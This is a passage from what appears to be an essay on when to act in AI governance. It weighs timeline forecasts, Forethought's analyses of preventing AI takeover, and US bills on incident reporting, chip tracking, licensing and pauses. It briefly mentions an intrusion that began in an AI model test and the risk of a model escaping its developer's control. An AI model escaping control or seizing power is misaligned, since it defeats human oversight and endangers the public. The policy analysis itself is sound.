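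He also gave this advice believing that there were decades left to build up resources. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. Twelve years have passed since then, and many forecasts now give earlier dates. Someone who accepts his reasoning today should probably spend less on recruitment and more on specific problems than he recommended.

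### Preparing for AI that comes early

Safety work done in 2050 can't help with AI that arrives in 2030. Cotton-Barratt (2015) built a model around this fact in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. It compares an extra year of safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with an extra year for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years.

When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work people put in. An extra year of work then does good in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total amount of work the problem will receive in time. A year added to ten does ten times as much good as a year added to a hundred. This gives

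value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon)

where p is the probability that AI arrives in that period and n measures how well aimed today's work is likely to be. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon, yet on their numbers an extra year of work on that possibility was about three times as valuable.

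A growth model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so r drops out and the answer depends on how much work each problem has already received. Using the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs are only the opinions of five to eight colleagues, who disagreed widely. In the direct model, combining the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The exercise doesn't establish which work is better, but it does show that a low probability of early AI isn't enough reason to ignore it.

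The inputs have also changed since 2015. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the direct model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both favour work on early AI. But far more people now do work that assumes AI will come soon, so adding one more person is less valuable.

### Working on the earliest changes

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to the order of events in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). It points out that AI will change many things at different times, and that the early changes will affect who has power and what tools people have when the later ones arrive.

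People today have a comparative advantage in governing the earliest changes, because their successors can deal with later changes but can't go back to influence these. The earliest changes are also easier for people today to predict. AI may eventually do much of the work of governing later changes, although some problems can't wait for that help.

Which interventions should come first depends on which changes AI brings first. If AI alters little until a sudden intelligence explosion, preparing to automate safety research is especially important. If it transforms the economy first, governments will need legal rules for AI agents while companies and social structures are changing fast. If it first changes how people find information and make decisions, they will need ways to tell which AI advisers to trust. People might also influence the order of these changes, for instance by speeding up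 tools that help rivals negotiate.

Forethought acknowledges two limits to this argument. The earliest changes may be too small to deserve much attention, and people may have to start preparing for some later ones now. Forethought also thinks a sudden intelligence explosion gets too much attention compared with the alternatives. METR's November report on Anthropic is some evidence against this view, since the faster progress METR found was barely visible from outside the company.

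### Planning for a wide range of dates

All of these arguments depend on when AI will transform the world, which nobody knows. In the essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord advises people to plan for the whole range of forecasts instead of choosing between short and long ones.

Even people known for expecting AI early are very uncertain. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work, but he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median is 2030, and he thinks there is more than a 10% chance it will come after 2050. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

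He warns officials against using this uncertainty to justify believing whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the danger just because it may stay quiet. Officials also can't wait for certainty, which probably won't come until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses are left.

Ord recommends *hedging*, meaning preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready then. He thinks most governments hedge too little. He suspects that specialists in AI risk may do it too much, and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

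For example, he estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

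A late arrival also makes detailed planning harder. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may see AI very differently. A plan that relies on a particular company's current head could be useless by then, while a well-trained inspectorate could probably adapt.

### An emergency measure or more capacity?

Ord restates Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which makes it easy to compare an emergency measure, such as a power to halt a dangerous AI system, with building a capacity, such as a trained inspectorate. The payoffs in the next table are invented. The last column shows the odds that someone much more confident in AI's early arrival would give.

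| Term in which transformative AI arrives | Payoff of emergency measure | Payoff of capacity | Odds from Kokotajlo's forecast | Odds if early arrival is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 10 | 1 | 28% | 70% |
| Next | 4 | 6 | 35% | 20% |
| The one after | 1 | 10 | 13% | 5% |
| Later | 0 | 10 | 24% | 5% |

With Kokotajlo's odds, the emergency measure scores 0.28 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.13 × 1 = 4.3, and capacity scores 6.1. With the other odds, the ranking reverses: the emergency measure scores 7.9 and capacity scores 2.9. If the later terms keep their relative odds, the two measures tie when the chance of arrival in the current term is about 40%. So two officials who agree about what each measure can achieve may choose differently if one puts that chance at 30% and the other at 50%.

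A government can fund both measures. If the benefit of each measure grows with the square root of the money spent on it, the best plan under Kokotajlo's odds is to spend about a third of the budget on the emergency measure and the rest on capacity. Under the other odds, the emergency measure should get about 88%. Both measures get some funding in either case because the first money spent on each does the most good.

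Estimating the payoffs is harder than doing this arithmetic. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate them for people who want to stop AI from taking control of the world. It considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, so two researchers estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other disasters in each scenario.

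One of them estimated that the future would be 29% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, and the other estimated 54%. Both rated 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger cut, so they should concentrate on early dates. Donors should concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Forethought describes many of its inputs as guesses and says it might have ranked the options differently on another day, so its distinction between researchers and donors is more useful than its percentages.

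### Five questions to ask of a proposal

These arguments suggest asking five questions about any proposed measure:

- When does its window close?
- How long does it take to work?
- Will other people do it later if nobody does it now?
- Can people undo it?
- Does it widen or narrow the choices available later?

The answers to the first two questions give the latest sensible starting date. Asking the third keeps people from spending scarce time on things that companies would soon do anyway. The last two are about option value, and matter most when nobody is sure the measure is right.

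Carvão and colleagues have built a tool that measures how strongly a proposal emphasises five goals, including safety, national security and competition between firms. It doesn't measure whether the proposal would work and isn't designed to show when to adopt it. A legislator could use the tool to see which goals a bill emphasises, then ask these questions to decide how soon the bill is needed.

The table gives rough answers for four measures under discussion in late 2026.

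| Measure | When its window closes | Time to work | Would others do it later? | Can people undo it? | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No clear date, but unrecorded incidents are lost | Months | Probably, but not for past incidents | Easily | Widens them |
| Chip tracking | Gradually, as untracked chips spread and China makes its own | One to four years | Partly, since Nvidia has begun | Fairly easily | Widens them |
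| Licensing law | Unclear | A year or more | Perhaps after a disaster | With difficulty | Depends on its scope |
| Negotiated pause | When one side becomes confident of winning | Probably years | Perhaps too late | Depends on the terms for resuming | Widens them if the pause can end |

### Incident reporting

A reporting rule is useful whether AI transforms the world in 2028 or 2048, and it costs little compared with the other measures. It should also start early because the first version will have faults, and a regulator needs time to find them. For example, staff at the British hospital described earlier reported only a sixth of the safety incidents that researchers found.

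California already has such a rule for the largest developers, and New York's starts in January. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow or shut down a system.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a large gap in the bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Two representatives introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Yet the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, because it began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

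Congress could fix this by covering internal models and tests that affect outsiders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to rework another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require wider incident reporting. The reworked bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, which would be more useful for this purpose because much of the recent acceleration has happened inside companies.

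### Chip tracking

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to help the American government detect when advanced AI chips are diverted to countries such as China. Possible methods include on-site audits and software that checks a chip's location. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed it.

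The act's progress shows how a focusing event can help a measure that was already drafted. In November a scandal linked Nvidia's leadership to a customer accused of supplying restricted chips to China, which gave supporters of tighter controls an opportunity. The scandal was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may produce a binding federal law sooner.

The timetable is slow. The version Huizenga proposed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to require them. The department then has until two years after the act becomes law to assess improvements, and up to two more years to require those. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that a version from May 2025 set 180 days instead of a year for the basic requirement. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal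 expertise, hopes officials will act before the deadlines.

Starting to track chips late does less damage when sales are growing quickly, provided the untracked chips aren't enough to build something dangerous. Suppose exporters sell one unit of computing power in 2026 and sales double every year. If tracking starts in 2028, the chips sold in 2026 and 2027 will account for 20% of the computing power sold from 2026 through 2029. Starting a year earlier would cut that to 7%. If sales stayed flat, the shares would be 50% and 25%.

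Companies may do some of this anyway. Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now says it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can show where the chips are. A law would still be useful, because a company can drop a voluntary rule once the scandal fades.

The act would provide only part of what an international agreement needs. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. The text also excludes chips inside the United States, and China probably wouldn't accept a treaty that counted only chips Americans had sold abroad. The department can waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much, among other conditions. Making the record compulsory would be an easy improvement,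 since, as Rehman argues, inspectors could later use the record to verify a treaty.

### A licensing law

A licensing law would require developers to get the government's permission before they release, or even train, a powerful model. The American AI Security Act, which two representatives introduced in November, comes close to this. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before its release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

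MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few inspectors would let models through unchecked, so staffing matters as much as legal power. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

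A review before release would miss dangers that arise earlier, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. A law covering training or internal use would cover those dangers, but it would be more intrusive and harder to enforce.

Anthropic's draft bill would create a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. This power is closer to an emergency stop than a licence, and it would work only if officials learned of the danger in time and could persuade a judge quickly.

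Full licensing is the hardest of these laws to reverse, partly because established companies may come to defend it. Carvão and colleagues also warn that detailed early mandates can fix a field's first assumptions in law. Every version of the law needs trained evaluators, secure facilities and access to models, so a government can start putting those in place while legislators debate the rest. It could also adopt a narrow emergency power now, in case the technology arrives early, and leave broader licensing until inspectors have learned which tests predict trouble.

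### A negotiated pause

A worldwide pause would probably take the longest to arrange and depends most on the other measures. Governments would have to agree on what stops, how to check that it has stopped, and what would allow work to resume. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bipartisan interest in banning superintelligence and an incoming representative who called for a pause on AI development. Neither is a negotiation, and the US–China talks have so far produced only an exchange of views.

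Deciding to prepare for a pause is separate from deciding to have one. Suppose chip records take a year to set up, inspection methods another two and the negotiation two more. A government that began in January 2027 and did these one after another would finish in January 2032. If Kokotajlo's odds are spread evenly within each presidential term, there is roughly a 54% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. If officials overlap the work and finish in three years, the chance that it arrives before they finish falls to about 37%. This is an example of Ord's serial depth, and it is a good reason for diplomats to start before the technical methods are ready.

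Preparation is also easier to defend than an immediate pause, because it would be useful even to a government that decides against pausing. Chip records help enforce export controls, and inspectors who can verify a treaty can also check whether a company is keeping its promises. The case for an immediate pause is stronger if irreversible harm is likely within a year or two and nothing else would prevent it. But the lack of any agreed way to verify compliance would then be a serious obstacle, and a failed attempt could make rivals less willing to try again.

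The two cheapest steps, incident reports and chip records, should therefore come first. Work on evaluators and treaty verification should start alongside them, because both take years. Governments can postpone decisions on broad licensing and a pause, but only if they make real progress on that preparation in the meantime.

### When urgency does harm

A government that always does the most urgent thing first may never start a slow project, because every year a short project looks more responsible, being the only kind that could help before the next year. Suppose a team can either complete a one-year project worth 2 every year or spend five years on a single project worth 20. Suppose also that each year there is a 15% chance that transformative AI arrives and makes any unfinished work useless. Over five years, the short projects are worth about 6.3 on average, and the long one about 8.9. The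 long project is better as long as the yearly chance is below about 26%.

Some urgent work also helps later. Forethought notes that research aimed at AI arriving early also trains people who can move on to other problems if it arrives late. But a crash programme to write emergency rules won't train new inspectors. A funder who wants both the rules and the inspectors should probably set aside part of the budget for slow projects in advance.

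Haste can also lead legislators to entrench a weak rule, especially when a federal law overrides state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed overriding only weaker state laws, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

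The difference matters because Congress will probably get some details wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But the cost of training a system with a given ability keeps falling, so dangerous systems could soon cost less than $100 million to train, and a new system has no revenue from the previous year. States could cover these systems before Congress fixes the law if federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

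Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, wants Congress to pass it in the few weeks before the new members arrive. The bill's power to shut down a dangerous system is a better reason to hurry than its limits on state laws, because the shutdown power might be needed in 2027 and the limits could do damage for much longer. If legislators need to override state laws to win enough votes, they can make the override temporary. An earlier draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for only three years.
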